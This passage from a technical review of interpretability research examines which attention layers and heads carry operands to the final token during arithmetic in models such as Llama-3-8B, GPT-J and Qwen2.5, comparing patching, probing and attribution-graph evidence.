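| Llama-3-8B | Two and three operands | Block one layer | 15, and 16 for all but two tasks | 0.50 and 0.53 | Necessary |
| Llama-3-8B | A + B + C | Replace one head's output | 15 for the second operand, 16 for the first | 0.50 and 0.53 | Normally used |
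| Llama-3-8B | Three-digit A + B | Zero attention from a layer onward | 16 is the last needed | 0.53 | Necessary if no later layer can replace it |
| Pythia-6.9B | A + B | Wait, then limited access | 9–15 | 0.31–0.50 | Sufficient for 62% of correct answers |
| GPT-J | A + B | Wait, then limited access | 9–16 | 0.36–0.61 | Sufficient for 65% of correct answers |

### What probes find at the last token

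*Addition in Four Movements*, Yan's probing study from 2025, offers a check that involves no intervention. It uses the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B and similar prompts. For each layer, Yan trained linear probes to read various properties of the sum from the vector at the last token, and divided the results into four stages:

| Stage | What becomes readable | Approximate layers |
|---|---|---|
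| Formula structure | Which of three kinds of addition the prompt contains | Peak at 10 for two-digit numbers; near 100% by 14 for four-digit numbers |
| Core computation | Whether a digit position produces a carry; the sum itself | Carries improve from 14 and the sum rises sharply at 16; both near 100% by 19 |
| Digits of the result | The hundreds, tens and units digits separately | High and stable after 28 |
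| Output | The right answer as the top token under the logit lens | First reached between 23 and 31 |

The second stage is consistent with the intervention results. Yan tested whether the probe could distinguish ten neighbouring sums, such as 500 to 509, which requires precise information about both operands. The probe's accuracy rises sharply around the layer where L16H21 moves the first operand and levels off three layers later. A few MLPs could combine the operands in those three layers. The paper's layer numbering may be off by one, but this would not change the conclusion.

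The first stage distinguishes three kinds of addition: a larger number plus a smaller one ("45 + 23"), a smaller plus a larger ("23 + 45"), and a number plus itself ("66 + 66"). Yan describes this as recognising the structure of the formula, but the kind of addition depends on how the two operands compare. If a probe can read it from the last token around layer 10, some information about the operands must have arrived there well before layer 15. The probe for the sum also begins to improve slowly from layer 8.

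This doesn't contradict Mamidanna and colleagues' result, because the model still adds correctly when their averages erase any such early information about the operands. Llama-3-8B thus appears to move some operand information to the last token earlier than it needs to. That information may be too coarse to compute an exact sum, and the model may not use it at all, since the probes give only correlational evidence, as Yan acknowledges.

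Reading operands from the last token can also make them seem to arrive at later layers than they do. In GPT-NeoX-20B, Baeumel and colleagues found that swapping attention outputs had its main effects in layers 12 to 19. Under the logit lens, the first operand became the top token in only 49% of prompts, at layer 21.4 on average, and the second in 45%, at layer 21.0. In 64% of cases, only one of the two operands appeared, although the model needs both to add.

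## What attribution graphs show about operand movement

Patching measures how much a model's answer depends on a chosen component, such as an attention head. An attribution graph traces how interpretable features, such as "the number ends in 9", influence one another on a single prompt. In March 2025, Anthropic published attribution graphs for the sum 36 + 59. They show in some detail what information about each operand reaches the equals sign, but not which heads carry it there.

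### From a model to a graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that learns to predict what the MLPs write. Its units are the features. Only a small fraction of them are active at any token, and many respond to something a person can name. A feature reads the residual stream in one layer, as an MLP neuron does, but it can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x⁽ˡ⁾ is the stream that the features in layer *l* read, their activations and the predicted MLP output are

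a⁽ˡ⁾ = JumpReLU(W_enc⁽ˡ⁾ x⁽ˡ⁾)

ŷ⁽ˡ⁾ = sum over all layers k ≤ l of W_dec⁽ᵏ→ˡ⁾ a⁽ᵏ⁾

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalises active features.

Ameisen and colleagues worked with a small 18-layer research model, 18L, and with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from 2024. When the largest transcoder replaced its MLPs, 18L predicted the same next token as before on only 50% of a varied set of prompts. To study one prompt, the researchers therefore add back the difference between the real and predicted MLP outputs as fixed "error nodes". They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values for that prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that, in the same construction, the matrices that determine what each head copies stay connected.

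The resulting model has the same activations and output as the original on that prompt. The graph's nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the errors and the likely outputs. The input to each feature is the sum of contributions from earlier nodes, and each edge gives the size of one contribution. The researchers then prune the graph, which typically removes 90% of the nodes and about 20% of the explained behaviour.

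### Why an edge does not identify a head

A transcoder feature reads and writes at a single token position, so a feature at "59" can influence one at "=" only through attention. The weight of the edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

edge(s → t) = a_s · Σ*ₗ* Σ*ₚ* (e_t · π*ₚ* d*ₗ*)

Here a_s is the activation of the source, d*ₗ* is the vector it writes in layer *l*, and e_t is the direction the target reads. The second sum runs over every path p from that layer to the target. The matrix π*ₚ* combines the steps of the path. Staying in the residual stream leaves the vector unchanged, and passing through a head multiplies it by the head's attention share and by W_O W_V.

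Suppose an "ends in 9" feature at "59" has an activation of 4. A head in layer 10 gives "59" an attention share of 0.8, and what it copies matches the target's direction with a strength of 0.5, so it contributes 4 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.6. A head in layer 12 with a share of 0.2 and the same strength contributes 0.4. The graph adds these into one edge with a weight of 2.0, which a single head in layer 5 could also have produced.

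It is easy to calculate how much a token contributes to a feature through one given head. *Circuit Insights* (2025) uses a formula from earlier transcoder research. With normalisation frozen, the contribution is the attention share times e_t · W_O W_V x*ⱼ*, where x*ⱼ* is the residual stream at the source token. But information can also pass through several heads in turn. In a model the size of Llama3-8B, 512 heads lie between a feature in layer 0 and one in layer 16. This gives 512 paths through one head and more than 120,000 through two, without counting the different intermediate tokens a two-head path could pass through.

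Because attribution graphs freeze attention patterns, they also don't show why a head attends to an operand. If the operator influences where later heads attend, as it may in Llama3-8B, the graph has no edge for that influence.

### The sum 36 + 59

Ameisen and colleagues gave both models the prompt "calc: 36+59=", because 18L adds much more accurately when the prompt starts with "calc:". 18L answers 98.6% of such prompts correctly, and Haiku answers 100%. Both models have similar families of features, but 18L's are less precise. The examples below come from Haiku.

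| Kind of feature | Token | Examples | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | "36" or "59" | Ends in 6; ends in 9; near 30 | One operand |
| Add | "=" | Add a number ending in 9; add a number near 57 | One operand |
| Lookup table | "=" | A number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 | Both operands |
| Sum | "=" | Sum ends in 5; sum near 92 | The sum |

To identify the features at "=", the researchers recorded their activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Some of these features, the add features, respond to only one of the two numbers, which is evidence that single operands reach the last token. This fits Nikankin and colleagues' finding that the main heads in Llama3-8B carry operands separately.

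*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes two parallel routes to the answer to 36 + 59. In the route that approximates the sum, an "add a number near 57" feature activates "a number near 36 plus a number near 60", which activates "sum near 92". In the route that computes the last digit, an "ends in 9" feature at the operand activates "add a number ending in 9", then "6 plus 9" and finally "sum ends in 5". Together, the two routes give 95.

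Interventions in Haiku support this division. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the "ends in 6" features at "36", the last-digit route weakened, the size route stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98. When they suppressed the "ends in 9" features, it answered 91. So attention seems to bring the last digit and the approximate size to "=" in forms that can be changed separately. The attention units that He and colleagues describe in Llama-3.1-8B divide up the operands similarly. But the Haiku interventions kept the attention patterns fixed, so they can't show whether a different operand would change where the heads attend.

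The categories may partly reflect the transcoder. In an August 2025 review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues warn that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures in a model. They cite addition, where Kantamneni and Tegmark found numbers arranged as a helix but the graphs contain separate lookup-table features. The heads may carry one continuous representation of 59 that the transcoder splits into "ends in 9" and "near 57".

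Add features are a better marker of the operands' arrival than sum features, which appear only some time later. Before the threshold is applied, the input to a feature computed directly from the operands is a sum of separate contributions from each. If such a feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it can't be a general "sum is 5" feature. The model therefore needs an intermediate step before the sum features, which the lookup-table features provide.

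Neither paper's text gives the layers of these features, although each feature belongs to one. For an acronym prompt in 18L, Ameisen and colleagues do report that the features promoting parts of the answer are in layer 13 and beyond. Both papers include interactive graphs but don't use them to derive a layer range for operand movement. They label sample features from 18L with layer numbers, but those from Haiku only as first, middle or final layer. A layer number for Haiku would not give a relative depth anyway, because the papers don't state how many layers the model has.

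Another of Lindsey and colleagues' examples shows that an operand need not appear in the prompt. Haiku completes a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* with the year 1995, and the same "6 plus 9" feature is active. The 6 comes from the volume number, but the 9 comes from the year before the journal was founded, which the prompt does not include. Replacing this feature with "9 plus 9" changes the year to 1998. A search for heads that attend to two written operands would miss part of this calculation.

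### Adding attention to the graph

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method in July 2025 so that it can identify heads. They trained a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a vector down into a few active features, on the residual stream at every layer. Edges then connect features only in adjacent layers, so an edge can pass through at most one head at a time. The contribution of head h to an edge, its "head loading", is

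loading(h) = a_s · a_t · (v_t · W_O W_V v_s) · A_h

where v_s and v_t are the vectors of the two features, a_s and a_t are their activations, and A_h is the head's attention share between the two tokens. Since h belongs to a known layer, this would give both the head and the layer of an operand transfer. The disadvantage is that influence through the MLPs is no longer linear, so it may depend more on the particular prompt.

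The extension also explains why a head attends to a particular token. The attention score is a product of the vectors at the attending and attended tokens, so Kamath and colleagues split it into contributions from pairs of features, one at each token. In an arithmetic prompt, this could show whether an operator feature at "=" makes a head attend to the second operand.

Kamath and colleagues used the method to study how Haiku checks a sum, rather than how it calculates one. Haiku answers "Yes" to "18+5=23?" and "No" if the 5 is replaced with a 6. From the "23" token, some heads attend more strongly to the second operand when the equation is right, and others when it is wrong. Features at "23" that represent numbers separated by 5 interact with the feature for "5" or "6" and help to produce this difference. They found no clear evidence that Haiku first calculates the sum and then compares it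 with 23.

These heads attend to an operand from the position of the proposed answer, not the last token, and they seem to pass on whether the numbers fit together rather than the operand's value. They are therefore not operand-moving heads in the patching studies' sense. Kamath and colleagues don't give the heads' layers or numbers.

### The start year in GPT-2 small

The two approaches can be compared on GPT-2 small, because Hanna and colleagues had already used path patching to find the heads that carry the start year. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes a cross-layer transcoder for this model, with 49,152 features in each of its 12 layers, and uses it to build an attribution graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Many of the features start at the token "11" and lead to the last token, but Goodfire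 analyzed only the features at the last token and did not identify any heads.

Goodfire gives a layer only for the feature with the strongest influence on the answer 18. This is feature 425104, in layer 8. The numbering apparently continues from one layer to the next, since 425,104 divided by 49,152 is 8.6, which falls in layer 8 when the count starts at 0. By the same calculation, all nine features that Goodfire describes are in layers 7 to 9. Six of them show the range of behaviour:

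| Feature | Inferred layer | Relative depth | Answers it promotes | Start years for which it has an effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 349410 | 7 | 0.67 | Around 11 | Only 11 |
| 425104 | 8 | 0.75 | Above 12, especially above 60 | Little dependence on the start year |
| 402486 | 8 | 0.75 | Small numbers | Below 27 |
| 399423 | 8 | 0.75 | Even numbers | Odd years |
| 461858 | 9 | 0.83 | About 10 to 30 | 6 to 14 |
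| 451291 | 9 | 0.83 | Above 39 | Most years, with gaps |

Feature 349410 is the most useful for estimating the layer by which the transfer has happened. It affects the answer only when the start year ends in 11, so this information must have reached the last token by the time the layer 7 MLP reads the residual stream. Path patching gives a compatible result, finding seven heads in layers 5 to 9, four of them in layers 5 to 7. But the heads' layers show where the year moves, which happens before an MLP reads it at the feature's layer.

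Goodfire selected features by their direct effect on the ten most likely answers, then chose clear or interesting examples by hand. This favours features that help produce the answer over those that first register the year, so the lack of features before layer 7 doesn't mean that the year arrives late.

The findings about layer 8 seem to conflict. Hanna and colleagues first saw a preference for larger years in MLP 9, whereas Goodfire's strongest feature for larger numbers, feature 425104, is in layer 8. The transcoder's design may explain the difference, because a layer 8 feature can write to the outputs of MLPs 8 to 11, and Goodfire added up everything a feature writes. Feature 425104 may therefore represent computation that GPT-2 small does in later MLPs, after L9H1 has delivered another copy of the year.

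### Arithmetic in open models

According to the August 2025 review, researchers had not yet reproduced the attention extension on open models. A related tool on Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research, can now generate graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that include as nodes the kind of attention units He and colleagues developed. Neuronpedia's demonstration uses a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, not a sum.

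Each of these units belongs to a single layer, so an operand's path through such a graph would show which layer moved it. He et al. found arithmetic units of this kind in layers 15 and 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, but they used path patching, not a graph. The original attention head can be harder to identify than the layer, because a unit can come from several heads. In Pythia-160M, about half of the units came mainly from one head, a quarter from two heads and the rest from three or more.

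Transcoders also give an upper limit on the layer by which operand information reaches the last token in Llama-3.1-8B. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) builds on a finding by Feucht and colleagues that 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP are central to addition. Three open transcoders contain features that closely match these neurons, and removing the features' contributions lowered addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. The operand information that these features use must have reached the last token by layer 18, at a relative depth of 0.59 if layers are numbered from 0. This fits the transfers in layers 15 and 16, but would fit much earlier ones equally well.

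### How narrow a range a graph can give

An edge from an operand feature in layer n to a last-token feature in layer m shows that attention carried information somewhere between those layers. In a sequential model such as Llama, the possible layers are n + 1 to m. In GPT-J, where attention and the MLP run in parallel, the last possible layer is m − 1. An edge from layer 0 to layer 18 in Llama-3.1-8B would leave 18 possible layers, from 1 to 18 (relative depths of 0.06 to 0.59), which is more than half the model. Patching identifies two layers.

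The upper end of the layer range is fairly reliable. Features read the original model's residual stream, so if a last-token feature in layer m responds to 59, some information about 59 has reached the last token by that layer. The earliest such feature gives the tightest limit. But that feature may respond only to a coarse property, such as whether the number is large, and the rest of the operand could arrive later.

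The lower end of the range is much less precise, because cross-layer transcoders tend to move features toward the start of the model. On a prompt about Copenhagen, Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features when they used a separate transcoder for each layer. The cross-layer version merged them into features in layer 1. If the same happens to an "ends in 9" feature at an operand token, the range begins near the first layer even if the heads copy the number much later. Separate transcoders for each layer could narrow the range, but they would make the graph more complicated.

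A graph can also miss a transfer. If the transcoder fails to represent an operand at the last token, that information is left in an error node, which has no incoming edges, so the graph can't trace it back to the number. Pruning can also remove weaker paths, including those through backup heads such as L15H31 in Llama-3-8B. Even with a complete graph, finding the layer within the range would require calculating head loadings or patching the heads.

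## How the prompt, the operation and the number format change the layers

Most of the layers reported so far come from prompts that contain little besides numbers and operators. In "226 - 68 =", each number already has its role in the calculation. With other prompts, the model may first have to link a number to a name, infer a rule from examples or assemble a number from its digits. Each of these steps can change the layers at which attention moves information and the tokens it moves information from.

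### Word problems and code

Mamidanna and colleagues found a two-layer route in Llama-3-8B, in which the last token can read other tokens only in layers 15 and 16. They tested this route on two-number problems in six wordings. The full model solves at least 99% of the problems in every wording except the bare equations. The table shows how many of these correct answers the model keeps when restricted to this route.

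| Prompt (addition version) | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| "A + B =" | 85.4% | 98.7% |
| "The sum of A and B is" | 100% | 100% |
| "What is the sum of A and B? Answer:" | 100% | 100% |
| "If you add A to B, you will get" | 99.5% | 90.5% |
| "John has A cookies. Jane has B cookies. Together they have" | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| "a = A; b = B; print(a + b) # should print" | 0.1% | 2.0% |

Prompt length can't explain the collapse, because the question in the third row has nearly as many tokens as the cookie problem. Mixing up a and b can't explain it either, at least for addition, where order doesn't matter.

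A better explanation is that the reduced model can't copy an operand to an intermediate token for a later head to read. Suppose the prompt begins "a = 5". The average at the "5" covers other prompts with a 5 in the same place, all of which also begin with "a =", so it can still encode that this 5 is the value of a. But the averages at the other tokens erase the 5. In the full model, attention could copy the 5 to the second "a", inside "print(a + b)", and a head in layer 15 or 16 could read it there. In the reduced model, the second "a" holds an average over many values, and later layers can't copy the 5 to it. In the cookie problem, the word "cookies" or the full stop after it could hold a similar intermediate copy.

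If this is right, Llama-3-8B links numbers to names or owners by moving them between earlier tokens, partly before layer 15. But the last token might instead read the numbers directly, in layers other than 15 and 16. Mamidanna and colleagues applied all their restrictions at once, so their test can't separate these explanations. A test could separate them by letting the earlier tokens exchange information freely while still limiting the last token to layers 15 and 16.

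Some evidence from another model suggests that names don't delay the calculation itself. In *Memory or Reasoning?*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a 48-layer model from Alibaba. They gave it expressions such as "(523 - 054) + 172 =" and the same problem as two equations, x = 523 - 054 and y = 172 + x. To read a result, they inserted the last token's vector into a run on an expression made of zeros and checked which number the model produced. Intermediate and final results became readable over similar layers in both versions. A story about a stock price gave lower and less stable success rates but a similar trend. The operands therefore have to arrive in time for much the same late MLPs, even if they take a longer route.

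### The four operations

The same two layers don't serve every operation equally well. For bare two-number prompts, Mamidanna and colleagues report how many correct answers each reduced model keeps:

| Model | Transfer layers | A + B | A − B | A × B | A ÷ B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 15–16 | 85.4% | 98.7% | 71.0% | 88.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15–16 | 77.1% | 88.9% | 50.3% | 77.9% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 9–15 | 62.0% | 55.1% | 78.0% | 49.0% |
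| GPT-J | 9–16 | 64.7% | 50.6% | 79.4% | 44.0% |

In both Llama models, multiplication is impaired most. This fits the larger multiplication circuit that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama3-8B, with heads as late as layer 22. In Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, multiplication does best, but these models solve only 13.1% and 31.6% of the multiplications to begin with, probably the easiest ones, such as products with 0 or 1. The researchers chose the layer ranges for these two models using addition, so another range might suit the other operations better.

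For addition in Llama-3-8B, the reduced model keeps 85.4% of the correct answers for "A + B =", but 99.5% for sums of three numbers and 100% for "The sum of A and B is". One difference is that the first prompt ends in "=", while the other two end in a separate space token. The last token may need a little more preparation when it is an equals sign, though nobody has tested this by changing only the final token.

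### A worked example before the problem

In *Interpretability Analysis of Arithmetic In-Context Learning in Large Language Models*, Polyakov, Hepting and colleagues (2025) gave Pythia-12B, Llama-3.1-8B, MPT-7B and OPT-6.7B three-number problems, each preceded by one solved example, as in "1 + 3 + 4 = 8. 2 + 2 + 6 =". The example raised accuracy from 28.3% to 52.1% in Pythia-12B and, with numbers up to 999, from 30.0% to 76.7% in Llama-3.1-8B. They analyzed only the problems that a model solved with the example but not without it.

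To find the route from the example to the last token, they patched the residual stream in Pythia-12B and Llama-3.1-8B. In both models, patching had a strong effect at the example's result, the "8", in earlier layers and at the final "=" in later ones. For OPT-6.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, they also used information flow routes, a method that traces backwards from the prediction and keeps every connection whose contribution exceeds a threshold. This method doesn't intervene on the model, so it shows where information flows but not whether the prediction depends on it.

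| Model | What moves to the final "=" | Layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B (32 layers) | Information from the example's result | 12–19 | 0.41–0.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Information from the example's result | "Middle layers" | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Operands of the new problem | 14–16 | 0.47–0.53 |

The operands of the new problem thus move in almost the same layers as without an example. The route from the example's result in Llama-3.1-8B is less certain because, according to an appendix, the result token stays active through the middle layers only at thresholds up to 0.04, and the main graph for this model uses 0.05. For Pythia-12B, the paper gives heatmaps but no layer range for the transfer. For MPT-7B, it covers only how the model processes the example's own tokens.

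The example's operands seem to have little effect on what the last token receives from the example. When Polyakov and colleagues replaced them with unrelated words or letters, Pythia-12B still solved 69.4% of the problems. It solved 37.4% when the example had a wrong result, such as 15 instead of 8, 30.6% when the result was written as "eight" instead of "8", and none when the result was not a number. Polyakov and colleagues conclude that a consistent format matters more than a correct example, but accuracy with the spelled-out result was only about 7 percentage points lower than with the wrong result, and a wrong result alone lowers accuracy by more than 60 points.

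Their second argument is stronger. They averaged the outputs of selected heads at the last token over many prompts with examples, covering several operations. They then added the sum of these averages to prompts without an example. For problems in digits, this raised Pythia-12B's accuracy as much as an example does, and it raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 30.0% to 55.0%. An average over many examples can't contain the operands of any one of them, so these heads must carry something more general.

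### Heads that carry a rule

An operand-moving head passes later layers a number to use, such as 68, while a rule-carrying head passes them information about what to do with the numbers. Patching between prompts that have the same examples but different final problems reveals operand heads, and patching between prompts that have the same final problem but different examples reveals rule heads.

In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) used the second kind of pair. One prompt contains sums whose answers are all one too high, such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", and ends in "3+3=", where the model should continue the pattern with 7. The other has correct sums and the same ending. Using path patching, they found what they call function induction heads, which attend from the last "=" to the answers in the examples. In Llama-3 8B these are L23H13 and L23H15, at a relative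 depth of 0.75, and L26H2, at 0.84. The main operand heads in this model are at 0.50 and 0.53.

This late position makes sense if the model first adds 3 and 3 and then changes 6 to 7. The best evidence comes from Gemma-2 9B, a Google model with 42 layers. When Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of six function induction heads with those from the partner prompt, accuracy on the false sums fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Both operands had therefore reached the last token without these heads. The same six heads help in a multiple-choice task where the model must shift its answer by one letter, so they can't be specific to operands.

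Each head supplies only part of the rule. When Ye and colleagues added the outputs of single heads to a prompt where the model would otherwise repeat a number x, L39H7 in Gemma-2 promoted x + 1, while L32H1 promoted all digits above x. The heads produced a clear "add one" only when combined.

Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, studied a rule that operates in much earlier layers. In their "add-k" task, Llama-3-8B-Instruct sees five examples, such as "3→8" and "10→15", and must complete "20→" with 25. They averaged each head's output at the last token over many prompts with the same k (5 in this example). They then searched for a small set of heads whose averages, added to a prompt without examples, made the model add k. They found 33, but only three needed averages specific to k: L13H6, L15H1 and L15H2. When the averages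 for the other 30 were taken over all values of k, accuracy was 79%, compared with 87% when the model saw real examples.

In ordinary runs with five examples, replacing the outputs of the three heads with their averages over all values of k lowered accuracy from 87% to 43%. Replacing the outputs of three other heads from the set almost never had much effect. The model still solved 43% of the problems, so other heads must also carry some information about k.

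| Model | Task | Rule-carrying heads | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Add k | L13H6, L15H1, L15H2 | 0.44, 0.50 |
| Llama-3 8B | Sums one too high | L23H13, L23H15, L26H2 | 0.75, 0.84 |
| Llama-2 7B | Sums one too high | Six heads in layers 29–31 | 0.94–1.00 |
| Mistral 7B (32 layers) | Sums one too high | Seven heads in layers 30–31 | 0.97–1.00 |
| Gemma-2 9B | Sums one too high | Six heads in layers 25–39 | 0.62–0.95 |

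The gap between the first two rows probably reflects the order of the calculation. In the add-k task, k is in effect the second number of a single addition, so it has to arrive before the MLPs do the addition. In the other task, the extra 1 is added to a sum the model has already worked out. The search methods may widen the gap. Ye and colleagues searched back from the output for heads that influence it directly, which favours late heads. Hu and colleagues added the averages a third of the way through the model, where the output of a head that normally adjusts a finished sum might have no useful effect.

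L15H1 and L15H2 are in the same layer as L15H13, the head that carries the second operand in bare equations. When a prompt includes examples, blocking all attention from the last token in layer 15 could make the model lose an operand, the rule or both, so the layer number alone doesn't identify which information moved there.

### Number sequences and longer expressions

The value of k in the add-k task doesn't have to appear in the prompt. L15H2 reads it mainly from the example answers, such as the "8" in "3→8", so information about the 3 must have reached the "8" before layer 15. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B* (Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar. Its sequences contain 29 different numbers, and the steps between them start to repeat after the 17th. A sequence that begins 403, 405, 400 might later continue 436,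 438, 433. To predict the 30th number, the model has to find the right earlier step and add it to the last number.

Linear probes could read this step at its own position from about layer 7. To find out when the last token collects it, Chowdhury and colleagues ran the model on a sequence consisting only of 100s. From a chosen layer onward, they inserted the vectors from a real sequence at one position, and from the next layer onward they gave the last token its queries from the real run. If the model then predicted 100 plus the step, the last token must have read the step from that position. This worked when the insertion began at layer 14, so the last token can still collect the step in layer 15 or later. Because the patch covers all later layers, the result doesn't identify a single transfer layer, but it is compatible with the layers for written operands.

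Both tasks differ from A + B + C, which Llama-3-8B answers correctly even if its tokens exchange no information about particular numbers before layer 15. To compute a difference between two earlier numbers, the model must first move information between their positions. The final transfer, from an earlier position to the last token, still seems to happen near the middle of the model.

In longer expressions, the transfer can happen in stages. Li and colleagues used a gradient-based approximation of patching to estimate the effect of each connection in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They called a head "late" if its strongest onward connection leads to an MLP at the last token. These heads are mainly in layers 23–37, at relative depths of 0.50 to 0.79. The "early" heads, all before layer 28, mostly parse the expression. For example, L19H19 carries the operator to the number that follows it.

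For expressions of the form (X₁ − X₂) + (X₃ − X₄), Li and colleagues describe four late heads:

| Head | Operands it attends to from the last token | Relative depth | MLP it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| L32H17 | X₂ and X₄ | 0.69 | 33 |
| L33H32 | X₂ and X₄ | 0.71 | 33 |
| L35H11 | X₁ and X₃ | 0.75 | 36 |
| L36H39 | X₁ and X₃ | 0.77 | 36 |

The intermediate results, such as X₁ − X₂, become readable mainly at MLP 33, and the final result from MLP 36. Replacing the outputs of the 32 heads most important to MLP 33 reduced the share of prompts with a readable X₁ − X₂ from 47% to 27%, and the share with a readable final result from 81% to 26%. Replacing the outputs of the 32 heads most important to MLP 36 reduced the share with a readable final result to 21% but left the intermediate results about as readable as before.

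As in Llama3-8B, the heads for the second number of each pair come before those for the first. But MLP 33 needs X₁ to compute X₁ − X₂, and L35H11 and L36H39 write too late to supply it. Other heads must bring X₁ and X₃ earlier, and L35H11 and L36H39 may deliver them a second time. L32H17 matters in expressions with addition or subtraction but has no effect, or even a harmful one, in those with multiplication or division.

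Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025) tested operator precedence in LLaMA 3.2-3B, a 28-layer model, in *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*. They used expressions such as "2 * (3 + 4) =" and set the attention output of one layer at a time to zero. Doing this in layer 0 made the model fail 95.7% of the problems it had previously solved, and doing it in layer 1 made it fail 42.2%. Layers after 19, at a relative depth of 0.71, had little effect. Since they removed attention at every token, the early damage may come entirely from parsing. The test therefore gives a rough limit on how late operands move but doesn't show which layers move them.

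### Number words and digits

The layers could also depend on whether a prompt writes its numbers as words or digits, but there is little evidence on number words. The effect of GPT-J's late MLPs peaks at the same layer for both formats, but this shows where the model calculates the result and is only indirect evidence of where it moves the operands. Polyakov and colleagues gave Pythia-12B both formats but averaged the patching effects over the two, so their results can't show whether the layers differ between formats.

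Patching results are harder to interpret when the tokenizer splits numbers into digits. Llama 3 has a single token for 226, whereas LLaMA 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 split it into "2", "2" and "6". In those models the operand occupies three positions, and the model cannot have the whole number until the "6". Early heads could gather the digits there and one later head could carry 226 to the last token, or several heads could carry the digits separately. A patch at a single position might then move only the hundreds or the units, and a head that attends to the "6" might carry either a digit or the whole number.

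A model that splits numbers into digits also predicts the answer one digit at a time. For 158, it predicts "1", then "5", then "8", each from a different last token. The heads that matter for one digit may not matter for the next.

Mamidanna and colleagues restricted their study to models with one token per number for this reason. In their waiting method, the average at the final "6" of 226 would also include 126, 346 and 986, so it would erase the number gathered there along with the other operand. If the model then failed, it might be because the digits weren't linked rather than because nothing was transferred to the last token. Keeping the whole number fixed in the average and letting its digits attend to one another could solve this, but Mamidanna and colleagues leave that extension to future work.

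The available evidence on models that split numbers into digits comes mainly from path patching in LLaMA2-7B and gradient-based estimates in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Li and colleagues padded every number to three digits, as in "054", to keep the digits in fixed places, but they report only which operand a head attends to, not which digit. They also report similar patterns for Gemma-2-9B but don't give the layers. Ye and colleagues used only numbers from 0 to 9 with Gemma-2, so no number was split.

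Qwen's late heads, at relative depths of 0.50 to 0.79, are deeper than LLaMA2-7B's key heads, at 0.41 to 0.56. The Qwen expressions are longer and need intermediate results, so heads could be moving operands for several more layers. Digit tokens alone can't explain the difference, because both models use them.

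## Relative depth across models and whether it scales with size

The table lists the main layer ranges found so far for moving operands to the last token, with layers counted from 0. An asterisk marks a range that depends on an inference about whether the paper's layer numbering starts at 0 or 1.

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Task | Method | What the range covers | Layer index | Relative depth |
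|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.1B | 12 | End year of a war | Path patching | All selected heads | 5–9 | 0.50–0.83 |
| GPT-J | 6B | 28 | Four operations | Patching whole attention layers | Layers with a strong effect | 11–18*, peak 13* | 0.43–0.68, peak 0.50 |
| GPT-J | 6B | 28 | A + B | Wait, then limited access | Layers that are enough | 9–16 | 0.36–0.61 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9B | 32 | A + B | Wait, then limited access | Layers that are enough | 9–15 | 0.31–0.50 |
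| Llama-3-8B | 8B | 32 | A + B + C | Wait, then limited access | Layers that are enough | 15–16 | 0.50–0.53 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 7B | 32 | Four operations | Path patching | Where most key heads are | 12–17 | 0.41–0.56 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20B | 44 | A + B, A − B | Exchanging one attention layer's output | Layers with a strong effect | 11–18* | 0.27–0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 14B | 48 | Expressions with several operations | Gradient-based patching | Where most late heads are | 23–37 | 0.50–0.79 |

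These ranges can't be ranked directly. GPT-2 small's range reaches deepest, but it covers every selected head and comes from a task with one operand. Llama-3-8B's range is the narrowest, partly because Mamidanna and colleagues looked for the fewest layers that would be enough. Method matters even within one model, since the two GPT-J ranges differ by two layers at each end.

Uncertainty about whether layers are numbered from 0 or 1 matters less. If the GPT-J patching study counts from 1, its range becomes layers 10–17, or a relative depth of 0.39–0.64. For GPT-NeoX-20B, the range in the table is one layer lower than the one Baeumel and colleagues report.

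The three rows for the waiting method come from one study, so they can be compared directly. Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3-8B both have 32 layers and similar numbers of parameters, yet their ranges share only layer 15, and the midpoints are 3.5 layers apart. Skill may explain the gap, since Llama-3-8B gets 96.2% of two-number sums right and Pythia-6.9B only 58.4%. Whatever the cause, the position can shift by several layers between models of the same depth, so an effect of size has to be larger than that to be noticeable.

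### A fixed layer or a fixed fraction

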